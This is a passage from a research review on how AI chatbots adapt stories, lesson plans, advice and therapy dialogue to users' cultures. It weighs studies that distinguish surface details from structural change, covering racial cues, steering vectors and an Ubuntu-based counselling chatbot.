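| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 11.7% | 55.2% |

The last column does not necessarily show a fault. Models mostly admitted the influence when the user had stated their race, and someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" presumably wants the model to take that into account. A Black student may be glad to hear about historically Black colleges, and a model that never mentioned them would serve that student worse. Whether a recommendation is relevant or a stereotype can depend on what the person asked for.

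The middle column is more troubling because most of these users had at most hinted at their race, and the model then told them that it had made no difference. The effect here is only 3 to 7 percentage points, though, and Kantharuban and colleagues found that dialect alone had little or no effect. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with a group had a more consistent effect.

Even when users stated their race, the models used the information crudely. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini's contained more than half. Llama represented a large and varied population with a few places, much as other models used the same few Pakistani or Italian names.

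Requests that gave no sign of race received much the same recommendations as those from White users, so leaving race out does not produce neutral advice either. Users of other races had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that fitted them equally well, which exposed them to stereotypes. Kantharuban and colleagues recommend that chatbots tell users when their identity has shaped an answer. *Reading Between the Prompts* found that a model can guess at a background users never stated, so they may not notice otherwise.

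### Is the third prediction right?

Nobody has yet tested the third prediction properly, by comparing the details models add with both members' priorities and outsiders' beliefs. The nine-country study covers only members, and Bhatt and colleagues did not use SeeGULL's North American ratings.

The prediction is most plausible for stories. When an Egyptian parent asked for a story without naming a setting, it was set in a desert three times in five. When researchers asked Indian readers to look for misrepresentations, the readers found that stories relied on what outsiders know about their regions. The prediction is least plausible for general descriptions of a country, where residents themselves often mentioned landmarks and berets. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's good results in *TALES* suggest that a stronger model may choose its details better.

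Some of the stereotypes may also come from what speakers of a language write about their own neighbours, rather than from outsiders. Giskard's *StereoTales* analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in 10 languages and found over 1,500 significant associations between groups of people and particular attributes. When 247 people rated how harmful these were, the harmful ones were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region. If models had learnt only one outside view of the world, the same harmful associations should appear in every language. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) offers a way to investigate this, because its stories combine eight languages with different assigned cultures, which lets researchers separate the effect of the language from that of the culture.

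## Do AI-written lesson plans go beyond added content?

Banks devised his four levels to grade what American schools teach, so they suit lesson plans better than bedtime stories. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) applied them to 310 civics lesson plans written by three chatbots.

Massachusetts has 53 standards for its eighth-grade course on government and civic life, covering topics from the Articles of Confederation to media literacy. The researchers asked ten local history teachers what they would type to get a lesson plan. Most wrote one broad request, and only two said they would ask for a revision, so the researchers used two short prompts. One was "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the name of the standard, and the other asked for a "highly interactive" lesson. In August 2024 they gave both prompts for each standard to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini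 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini produced eight fewer plans than the others because it returned no plan for some standards, including ones on elections and political protest.

The plans contained 2,230 activities, such as warm-up discussions, group exercises and homework. The researchers gave each activity one of Banks's levels, or a zero if it had no multicultural content. They defined such content broadly, to include voting rights and the experiences of marginalised groups, but an activity needed a specific example to count, so one that only mentioned "civil rights" scored zero. All four researchers coded the first 12 plans together. Two then coded the full set, the other two checked the codes, and the group settled disagreements by discussion.

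| Chatbot | Activities | No multicultural content | Contributions | Additive | Transformation | Social action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 775 | 708 | 2 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 775 | 741 | 1 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 680 | 639 | 1 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 2,230 | 2,088 (94%) | 4 | 137 | 1 | 0 |

The published table accounts for 142 coded activities, while the text gives 144, with 2,086 left uncoded. This difference of two activities does not change the pattern.

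In one of the four contributions activities, the teacher presents brief profiles of John Adams, Abraham Lincoln and Rosa Parks as people who showed political courage. In a typical additive activity, groups of students each study a protest, such as the 1963 March on Washington or the Hong Kong protests of 2019. The plan adds these events but offers no sources or guidance for looking at them from the participants' point of view.

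Only one activity was coded as transformation, the third level in Banks's model. It came from Gemini and has pupils consider future directions for civil rights activism and policy. The code is generous, and a stricter coder might have found no transformation at all, because Banks's third level requires pupils to see events from the viewpoint of people the textbook leaves out.

### Leaving people out

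Unlike the weak lessons that Banks and Ladson-Billings described, the chatbots' plans contained almost no heroes and holidays. Most activities included no diverse history at all, and when a plan did include it, it was nearly always at the additive level.

The plans mostly lack multicultural content, partly because the prompts named no community and did not mention diversity. The study therefore shows what these chatbots treated as an ordinary civics lesson, not how they adapt one. The plans mostly fall below the lowest level of Banks's scale, at the mainstream curriculum that he wanted schools to reform. This omission is a different fault from token adaptation, since a teacher who holds a Kwanzaa party has at least noticed that the curriculum lacks something. The five predictions do not cover omission.

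Some of the omissions are hard to defend. A ChatGPT plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability mentioned no campaigner for women's or disabled people's rights, and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments that ended slavery and extended citizenship and the vote, but left out Frederick Douglass and Ida B. Wells, so pupils would learn that the law changed without learning about the Black Americans who fought to change it.

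However, the 94% figure overstates the problem. It counts every quiz and warm-up, as well as lessons on topics such as the structure of state government, where a teacher might not include much diverse history either. When whole lessons are counted, 25% of ChatGPT's, 23% of Copilot's and 27% of Gemini's had at least some multicultural content, according to *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* (Klein, 2025). Trust told Klein that even these shares might be artificially high, because such content appeared almost only where the standard concerned diverse groups. Massachusetts has more standards of that kind than many states.

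Splitting lessons into activities may also hide structural change, because a change of viewpoint can build up over a whole lesson. Coding each part of Gertrude Winston's sweet potato project alone, for example, would make the baking look like a contributions activity. However, the researchers read the full plans and describe no lesson that changed the viewpoint in this way.

The study did not compare the chatbots' plans with similar plans written by teachers. Trust and colleagues cite research that found similar gaps in materials on Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell lessons to one another, so the chatbots may be reproducing a common kind of human lesson. Maloy told Klein that pupils taught from these plans would get a conventional textbook in another form.

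The plans were also alike in ways unrelated to culture. A lesson on the three branches of government and a lesson on political protest followed the same sequence of introduction, activities, discussion and assessment. This fits the rival explanation that models write similar text for everyone. The researchers coded the activities with Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking tasks from remembering facts to creating something new, and placed 45% at the lowest level and only 10% in the top three levels. Ladson-Billings's first criterion is academic success, and lessons so focused on remembering facts would have difficulty meeting it, whatever history they contained.

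Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson changed this only a little. The share of Gemini's activities that required only remembering fell from 61% to 43%, but the share in which pupils created something went from 9% to 8%. Gemini put nearly half of its demanding activities in extensions at the end, so a teacher who ran out of time would drop them. Of its 65 extension activities, 55 reached the top three levels, compared with 58 of the 615 activities for class time.

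### Asking for more diverse history

The fourth prediction is that a model asked for more culture will add details without changing the structure. The civics study cannot test this, but a follow-up comes closer. In *Whose Histories Will a GenAI Tool Generate?*, Maloy, Gattupalli and Trust (2025) tried two ways of getting ChatGPT-4 to write more diverse lessons on the Space Race. They either wrote Banks's levels into the prompt or gave the chatbot material that teachers had collected on an open wiki, including primary sources and diverse content.

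Both changes brought the experiences of African Americans and women into the lessons, but mainly at Banks's lower levels. Two possible lessons on the Moon landing illustrate what the higher levels would involve. One adds a profile of Katherine Johnson, a Black mathematician who calculated spacecraft trajectories for NASA. The other starts with the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy, who led poor families to the launch site on the eve of Apollo 11 to protest against the nation's spending priorities. Pupils would then have to ask who gained from the Space Race and who paid for it, and they would read the textbook's account of a national triumph differently. That lesson could include Johnson too, but adding her would not by itself change how pupils read the textbook's account.

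This supports the fourth prediction fairly well, because the prompts did more than vaguely ask for more diversity. One of them included the scale that describes what a better lesson looks like. The wiki material is also relevant to the explanation that models lack the facts, since supplying content did not reliably change how the lesson used it. But the study covers one topic and an old model, and "mainly at the lower levels" means some lessons may have done better.

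Diverse content began to expand when the prompts told ChatGPT to use established teaching frameworks such as Bloom's taxonomy. This may be because evaluating a decision, unlike recalling a date, requires pupils to consider people who disagreed about it. If so, teachers might get more diverse content by asking for tasks that require harder thinking than by asking for more cultural content. Maloy and colleagues themselves conclude that teachers need to keep prompting and to add their own historical knowledge.

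### When the teacher supplies the local knowledge

A planning tool can prompt the teacher for that knowledge before it writes anything. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education*, Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues (2025) tested a customised version of ChatGPT that prompts teachers for local languages, practices and examples. Four Ghanaian specialists in science, maths, computing and arts education each chose a national lesson plan, used the tool to make a matching one and compared the two.

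In the national plan for the computing lessons, pupils look up and discuss three principles of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the chatbot's version, which mixes English with Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, pupils work through situations they might meet, such as someone sharing their mobile-money PIN, a teacher changing a mark without telling the pupil, or an attendance file that nobody can use because it is locked in the headteacher's drawer.

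Pupils learn the principles by working through these examples, so the cultural content is more than decoration. But the lesson keeps the aim set by the national curriculum. In 2014 Ladson-Billings made the same criticism of capable teachers who used cultural knowledge to explain a lesson without changing its purpose. The example of the headteacher's drawer would also work in Ohio, so the lesson may be better because it is concrete, and only partly because it is Ghanaian.

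The specialists scored the AI-written lessons on 25 items. The lessons averaged 4.0 for alignment with the curriculum, 3.5 for freedom from tokenism and 3.25 for reflecting local realities, but only 2.0 for sensitivity to historical injustice and 1.75 for challenging the assumption of a single culture. The Massachusetts results were similar, in that local content was easier to obtain than a different viewpoint.

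The scores should be read with caution. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 3, yet many scores are 4. Each subject has one score per item, and the specialists rated lessons generated from their own prompts. The maths lesson got 4 for freedom from tokenism but only 1 for avoiding stereotypes, which is odd if stereotyped details count as token. In their written comments, the specialists generally preferred the AI-written lessons to the national plans. But one wrote that most of the translations were inaccurate, a serious fault in a bilingual lesson, and another pointed out that some pupils don't speak the local language.

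CulturAIEd, the tool that Wang and colleagues built for adapting lessons about AI, gives the teacher a larger role. It takes in information about the pupils, gives feedback on an activity using a rubric for culturally relevant pedagogy, and suggests changes. The teacher decides what to do with the suggestions. This could help with the problem in the civics study, because checking an activity against a rubric can reveal gaps that a busy teacher would not have thought to ask the tool to fill.

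Wang and colleagues report a gain in confidence among only four teachers. A pilot this small can show that teachers can use the tool and which features they like, but not much more. If confidence were as likely to fall as to rise, all four teachers would become more confident by chance one time in 16. Confidence is also a poor guide to quality, since a teacher could feel more confident after adding a Kwanzaa party. In a stronger test, outside readers would apply Banks's levels to lessons from before and after teachers used the tool, without knowing which were which.

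### What Hawaiian educators say a model cannot supply

Hawaii requires its education standards in all subjects to include Hawaiian language, culture and history, and 22 public schools have programmes taught mainly in Hawaiian. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators from schools with these programmes about using language models to teach computer science, and interviewed four.

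One interviewee, a teacher, had used AI tools to make culturally relevant materials. She found that even when she asked for something specific, the tool "kind of just moves the words around", which matches the fourth prediction. She also said that ChatGPT presented the colonisation of Hawaii in a positive light. Another interviewee had to push a chatbot to use Hawaiian terms and got travel-brochure phrases like "in the lush tropical paradise of Hawai'i".

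A third interviewee had some success only after asking for output "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology", meaning a Hawaiian understanding of what knowledge is and where it comes from. She found it strange that asking for a lesson in Hawaiian would produce a Western lesson in Hawaiian words. Her experience counts somewhat against the prediction, since the right request did improve the result, but making that request took a teacher who already knew what was missing.

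Other objections concern things that better prompts would not provide. A teacher in rural Maui uses *mo'olelo* (stories and legends) from the school's own town because his pupils respond to them best. He learns them from his wife, who grew up there. On field trips, community members tell their own stories, and sometimes the speaker is a pupil's uncle or auntie. A model could retell those stories if someone recorded them, but the lesson would lose a relative whom the school treats as an authority. Winston's sweet potato project similarly depended on a parent.

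The educators also wanted to know where a model's information came from. Much of the knowledge they trust is passed down by elders by word of mouth or kept in a few Hawaiian-owned archives. A librarian explained that a written *mo'olelo* records where the story began and who passed it on, while Western authorship credits whoever wrote it down. A chatbot that retells the story fluently but without this history leaves out part of what makes the story trustworthy. One survey respondent worried that AI would misinterpret Hawaiian culture and then become "some kind of authority over it."

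Despite these criticisms, 12 of the 15 survey respondents said they would use an AI tool designed for Hawaiian immersion teaching, and the other three were unsure. Fourteen found it very or extremely challenging to find culturally relevant computing materials in Hawaiian, and one interviewee described lessons that took several teachers about six weeks to build. Without AI, many of these teachers would realistically have no such lessons. The sample is small, though, and four of the 15 had never used AI. The sharpest criticisms come from a few interviewees describing outputs that the researchers did not code.

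Teachers elsewhere report similar limits. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Cultural Distance Between Models Default and Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States who used AI in their work. The teachers could get a polite email or a lively warm-up with little effort, but culturally relevant activities took much more. For some Indigenous cultures, no amount of effort was enough. A teacher in Taiwan wanted to explain the difference between two villages' versions of raw meat marinated with millet, but ChatGPT did not recognise it, so the model fell short even on food, which is part of surface culture. The teacher, who is not a member of the tribe, usually consults the village elders.

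Local knowledge does not guarantee a careful lesson either. A South African teacher told Xiao and colleagues that she rewrites AI suggestions about Shakespeare to make them relevant to her pupils. For example, she said that many South African cultures forbid divorce, so women may poison their husbands instead. The comparison goes beyond changing names by putting marriage at the centre of the play, but it is also a sweeping claim about many families, though her pupils can at least challenge it.

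### Lessons for "struggling" schools

A prompt can change more than a lesson's details without improving the lesson. In *ChatGPT's Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel (2026) had ChatGPT-4 write five-lesson units on probability for eighth-graders working at grade level. Some prompts gave no information about the school. Others described it as "successful", with high exam scores and all graduates going on to four-year colleges, or as "struggling", with low scores and few graduates going on to four-year colleges. Three runs of each prompt produced 45 lessons.

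The basic format was much the same in all three sets, with the teacher showing and explaining things far more often than drawing out pupils' ideas. But the units for successful schools contained extra mathematical concepts and more advanced technology, while those for struggling schools had more monitoring and reinforcement. The units for struggling schools also had 11 instructions to encourage pupils or otherwise attend to their feelings, compared with one for successful schools and none when the prompt did not describe the school.

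With only three runs per prompt, some of these differences may be chance. The labels also describe results rather than culture, although Rubel and Goidel chose them because American educators often use them as code for race and class. Still, the differences suggest that models may change more than the surface of a lesson. One sentence about the school affected what pupils would learn, in a direction Ladson-Billings opposed. Margaret Rossi, by contrast, taught algebra to her whole sixth-grade class in a low-income district. Encouragement is welcome, but Ladson-Billings did not accept it as a substitute for the maths.

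### Newer models

No published study seems to have coded lessons from 2026 models against Banks's levels or the three criteria of culturally relevant pedagogy. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models newer than those in the civics study, but its 15 plans are for high-school physics. *First-Year Teachers Navigating Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a case study presented in April 2026, followed two elementary teachers over two years. AI helped them brainstorm and adjust lessons for multilingual pupils, but they also ran into ethical concerns and technical limits.

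The finding that AI-written lessons rarely go beyond added content therefore rests mainly on chatbots from 2024. Current models write much better, and many teachers now exchange several messages with a chatbot instead of taking its first answer. Repeating the civics study would be easy, since the standards and both prompts are public. Adding a third prompt that describes a particular class would show whether a newer model still leaves people out even when told who the students are.

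## Why do models stay at the surface, and can they be moved?

The remedy for surface adaptation depends on its cause. A model that lacks facts about Ghana needs better sources, while one that has the facts and leaves them out may only need a better prompt. Researchers have suggested that models learn about many cultures from outsiders' writing, that a country's name leads them to produce a few closely associated words, and that training on people's preferences favours one standard kind of answer. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

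### An outsider's viewpoint

If outsiders write much of the text about a culture, a model may learn their viewpoint along with their facts. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) looked for that viewpoint by having five models write interviews between a reporter and local people. The 4,000 prompts covered ten countries and varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider.

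In scripts written by GPT-4o, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of those set in the United States, 42% in China, 51% in India and 73% in Papua New Guinea. All five models showed a large gap between the United States and Papua New Guinea. Reporters in American scripts asked about personal choices and self-reflection, while those in Chinese and Pakistani scripts focused on tradition and its conflict with modern life. Distinctive words in the scripts included "inclusion" for the United States, "lantern" for China and "devotion" for Pakistan.

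These results count partly against the first prediction, because the country changed what the interview was about, although the change went towards a stereotype.

The study shows that models often write like outsiders, but not that they learnt to do so from outsiders' text. Wan and colleagues suggest unfamiliarity with other cultures as a cause, and *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues that a model is far more likely to have been trained on text about Christmas than about Diwali. Having too little text about a culture is a different problem from having text written by outsiders. The scripts' language may also matter, since a reporter writing in English about Papua New Guinea may well have foreign readers who need things explained.

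### What a country's name calls up

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced a model's words back to its training text. They used OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text anyone can search. The model completed sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and completed similar sentences about clothing.

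For each food or garment, the researchers looked for documents that linked it to the culture. A document counted if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined and mentioned the item in the same stretch of text. If it mentioned the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others, the two had to appear within two sentences of each other. The contribution score is

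number of documents linking the item to the culture ÷ number of documents mentioning the item

If 1,000 documents mention biryani and 300 link it to India, India's score for biryani is 0.3. Li and colleagues usually called an item memorised for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures that received the item.

By this measure, the model had memorised 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing. Many of the others were generic, such as chicken and jeans, which the model gave to more than half of all cultures. Some, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour, belonged to a different culture. Cultures that appeared often in the training text received more memorised items, and some rarer cultures received none.

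The model therefore produces distinctive words for a country mainly when its training text contains enough about that country. Otherwise it produces generic words such as "T-shirts" and "chicken". This helps explain why the same details recur, but not why a plot stays the same, because the completions were at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words), too short to show a plot. The link to the training text is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the model without the documents they identified.

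### Preference training

After learning from large amounts of text, most chatbots receive further training based on which answers people prefer. If raters prefer answers with a brief introduction, a numbered list and an encouraging ending, the model may use that structure for users in both Karachi and Cleveland.

Preference training is a plausible explanation but has the least direct evidence. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) mentions human feedback as one way in which some cultures' norms could become over-represented, but does not test this. Li and colleagues found generic and repeated details in a model that had not yet had preference training, so this training cannot be their only cause. Its effect on structure is still unclear. Researchers could compare one model's responses to requests from several communities before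 and after preference training, but no published study seems to have done this.

### Knowledge that models have but do not use

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they specified pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap.

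They measured the gap in seven models with nearly 12,000 two-choice questions for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Some questions asked which of two names or cities was more likely to be the user's, and others covered food, customs and laws. Each question appeared in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap is a model's accuracy in English with the country stated minus its accuracy in the local language with no country stated.

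The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for Gemma 2 27B compared with 35 for the 9B version, and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 37 for the 8B version. Users could reduce the gap sharply without naming a country, by putting one local word, such as a dish or a currency, before the question.

Missing knowledge therefore can't explain all surface adaptation, because these models had often learned the local answer but didn't give it. But the results by question type show that some of the gap is reasonable uncertainty. The table gives the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were local. The last column gives the share with steering, which changes the model's internal state.

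| Type of question | Language only | Country stated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's likely city | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| User's likely name | 61% | 91% | 74% |
| Food, traditions and laws, written by OpenAI's o1 | 56% | 79% | 61% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 86% | 77% |

The gap was largest for cities, where the model had the least reason to be confident. A Russian speaker may live in Chicago, so choosing Chicago doesn't show that the model lacks cultural knowledge. Without a stated country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which is more sensible than guessing. On CulturalBench, stating the country added only 11 points.

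Stating the country also had a drawback, as it made answers to the same request more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five of the models 24 open requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 answers to each. Average similarity, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, rose in all five models. It went from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the rise for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was within the margin of error.

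The answers also became more stereotyped. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers by Gemma 2 9B and judged the one with the country stated to be more stereotyped in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the language. It picked the one without a stated country in about 1% of cases or fewer. This difference is partly automatic, because an answer that never mentions a country can hardly stereotype its people. Still, it fits the fourth prediction, that asking for more culture mainly adds details.

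### Steering a model from the inside

Steering tries to get the benefit of stating the country without those costs. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the activations for prompts that stated a country and for the same prompts without it, and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = average activations with the country − average activations without it

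The result, *v*, is a steering vector. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations at one layer (2*v* at layer 25 for the open requests). A vector calculated only from questions about names also produced more local answers to questions about cities and food, so it seems to capture something more general than a list of names.

On the two-choice questions, steering helped much less than stating the country, except on questions about cities. On CulturalBench it added only about 2 points. On the open requests, steered answers were more varied than those with the country stated in all five languages. GPT-4o rated them as less stereotyped in every language except French, and as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. But the margins of error overlap in all but one language on each measure, and no one from these cultures judged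 the answers.

Steering changed details but left the structure mostly unchanged. When asked for a local recipe, the model first wrote one for ribollita, a Tuscan soup. With American steering, it wrote one for Texas chili in the same layout, with a title, a short description and a list of ingredients. The researchers note that steered answers kept the structure of the originals. The details could also be wrong. When asked for a traditional dance and steered towards Bangladesh, the model chose Bharatanatyam, which it itself described as coming from Tamil Nadu in India.

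### Whose structure is the default?

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, give good reason to doubt that keeping the same structure for everyone is neutral. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

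The suggestions cut the average time per text by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Indians accepted more suggestions, and about 53% of their text came from the AI, compared with 42% for Americans. They also edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts and gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

Indian and American texts were more alike when written with AI, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6% of the time on texts written without AI and 83.5% on texts written with it. Some of this convergence could come from details, since GPT-4o's first suggestions were always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Three Indians writing with AI chose sushi, compared with none of those writing without it.

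The emails are better evidence about structure because they contain no dish or festival to replace. On emails alone, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 55% for always guessing the larger group, so the emails had lost most of what identified the writer's country. However, the classifier used a numerical summary of each email that mixes wording with organisation, so stock phrases could have caused much of the drop. "Finds you well" was among the most common suggestions.

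With AI, Indians' texts also became more like those of Americans writing unaided, by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts became more like those of unaided Indians, by 0.12. Both groups may have been moving towards GPT-4o's own style, which is somewhat closer to American writing. These effects are small, and they are less certain than they look because the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts from 118 people as independent.

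Two essays on Diwali illustrate how a writer using AI can keep a festival's visible details but lose its religious meaning. An Indian writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps, sweets and fireworks but described the festival as a time for family gatherings and joy, and left out worship. Different people wrote the two essays, so the comparison doesn't prove the pattern.

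### A counsellor named Karabo

One recent project set out to change the structure. In *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot they built for South Africans with symptoms of depression and anxiety. It uses cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They considered the standard therapy too focused on the individual, so they revised it using Ubuntu, a Southern African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are". They distinguish surface changes from deep ones much as Resnicow did in public health.

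| Level | What changed |
|---|---|
| Deep: encouraging helpful activities | Social participation, prayer and cultural practices replace a focus on exercise, journals or hobbies |
| Deep: questioning negative thoughts | The chatbot asks how the user's family might see the situation, as well as what evidence supports the thought |
| Surface: language | Simple English, with everyday words such as "tired" in place of clinical terms such as "depressed" |
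| Surface: manner | A familiar South African name (Karabo), respectful titles, local metaphors and religious references |

In principle, the deep changes are structural because they alter the actions and ways of thinking that the therapy encourages. To build them in, the researchers took 5,711 exchanges from CACTUS, a collection of artificial therapy sessions, and used an older OpenAI model to rewrite the counsellor's replies in five steps. The model added Ubuntu, simplified the language, removed clinical terms, and then added Bible verses and African proverbs where they seemed suitable. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini further (fine-tuned it) on the rewritten exchanges.

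The rewriting left the clients' words unchanged, so the training data still contained the original, mostly Western problems. Forane and colleagues also acknowledge that the model doing the rewriting had learnt about Ubuntu from largely Western text. Their account of what the rewriting added is inconsistent. They base the framework on connectedness, competency and consciousness, but when describing the rewriting step, they define the same "3Cs" as control, commitment and challenge, which come from work on resilience.

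Three psychology experts rated samples of the rewritten data on a five-point scale. Ubuntu, simpler language and everyday terms together averaged 3.82, proverbs averaged 3.86, and Bible verses averaged only 2.36. One psychologist would generally keep religious comments out of therapy. The researchers respond that spirituality is central to many African communities, but they recommend letting users choose whether to include it. Giving users that choice seems right, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to assume, where appropriate, that the user was Christian.

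The researchers tested the finished chatbot on nine fictional cases written with a psychologist. An automatic tool called UniEval scored the replies for naturalness, clarity and coherence, and most averages were above 0.9 out of 1. These scores don't measure cultural fit, which the researchers judged themselves by reading the conversations. No real users took part.

The conversations suggest that the structural change was only partly successful. In the best example, a user felt out of place in a new role at church, and Karabo quoted a Bible passage comparing the community to a body with many parts. This gave the user a communal way to think about the problem. But many replies were generic. One user, an eldest child supporting a whole family, felt that God no longer listened to their prayers. Karabo suggested talking to someone trusted, which would have suited an American user equally well,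 and didn't mention the prayers. Karabo also seems to have repeated itself, since another user asked, "Didn't you just ask this question?"

Karabo went against the framework in one reply, telling a user who feared rejection by their family, "It's important to do things that make you happy and feel good". The researchers point out that an answer closer to Ubuntu would have helped the user work with the family on their differences.

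The project therefore changed many details and, in a few replies, the reasoning. We can't tell whether the training caused this, because the chatbot's instructions also described Ubuntu and included directions to use scripture and idioms. The researchers did not give the same instructions to an ordinary GPT-4o-mini for comparison.

### Searching, retraining and rewriting

Another approach is to give a model relevant text while it writes. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did this with Google search and with a database of cultural facts. Search raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on factual questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. For example, search let the model identify Coffee as the country's most popular sports team.

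However, search also made Gemini much more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype when it should have said it was unsure. Nine people from each of ten cultures rated its stories and other open answers for cultural awareness, and neither search nor the database made a detectable difference to the ratings. In one story about a meal in Mexico, both methods added specific dishes and games. Retrieval therefore improved the details in some answers, but the study gives no evidence that it improved their structure. Search sometimes led Gemini to summarise the subject when the prompt asked for a story.

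The Hawaiian educators wanted a community source, with elders or local archives deciding what to include, but the database combined four existing research collections. In two of them, about a fifth to a quarter of the entries concerned the United States. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) instead extracts cultural knowledge from language models and adds it to prompts for stories set in China, Egypt and Indonesia. It rates the stories for cultural relevance, fluency and coherence, so a story could score well if it had more cultural markers but kept the same plot.

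Training can also target less visible features of language. In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a model to separate the task from explicit cultural concepts, such as idioms and forms of address, and from subtler signals, such as tone and indirectness. The model then checks its answer against the cultural identity it has inferred and revises it if the two don't fit. CALM did better than earlier methods on several tests of cultural understanding. It targets what Hammond calls shallow culture, the unspoken rules of everyday interaction, which goes beyond names and dishes. But better test scores don't show that the model reorganises advice or stories. The paper's opening example also treats beef as a bad recommendation for a user from Varanasi, which assumes the person's diet from their city.

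Having a model criticise and rewrite its own draft has produced the clearest change in viewpoint. Wan and colleagues had models check their interview scripts against fairness guidelines and revise them. On average, this reduced the gap between the United States and the other nine countries by 61%, or by 63% when one copy of the model criticised the draft and another rewrote it. Just adding the guidelines to the prompt worked less well.

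A change from an outsider's to an insider's viewpoint would be structural in Banks's sense. But the gap would also shrink if the American scripts sounded more like an outsider's, and a judge may respond to wording alone. *Not What, But How* (2026), which uses a similar distinction, lists "I", "we" and personal experiences among the signs of an insider, but a model can easily write "we" and invent the experiences.

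Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no published tests of the remedies on the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models had smaller gaps in Veselovsky and colleagues' study, so newer ones may need less help to apply their cultural knowledge, but they would not necessarily organise their answers differently.

No one seems to have tested clarifying questions directly either, although it would be easy to do. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's refusals to guess a user's city, but a refusal leaves the user to work out what the model needs to know. Researchers could give a model the question about saving for a wedding in Karachi and let it ask one thing before answering, such as which costs the family expects to pay. They could then compare its answer with the one it gives when the prompt only names Pakistan, to see whether the savings plan changes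 or only the food.

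## Does structural adaptation serve people better than surface adaptation?

Even if a clarifying question led to a better savings plan for the parent in Karachi, the parent might not save more. Most of the evidence on how adaptation affects people comes from health programmes and schools.

### One app in two versions

The most direct comparison is a trial of Step-by-Step, a self-help app for depression that the World Health Organization developed with partners in Lebanon, Germany and Switzerland. Over an introduction and five sessions, an illustrated character tells the story of his recovery and an illustrated doctor explains exercises. Heim, Burchert and colleagues randomly assigned Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany to one of two versions of the app (*Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme on Its Acceptability*, 2024).

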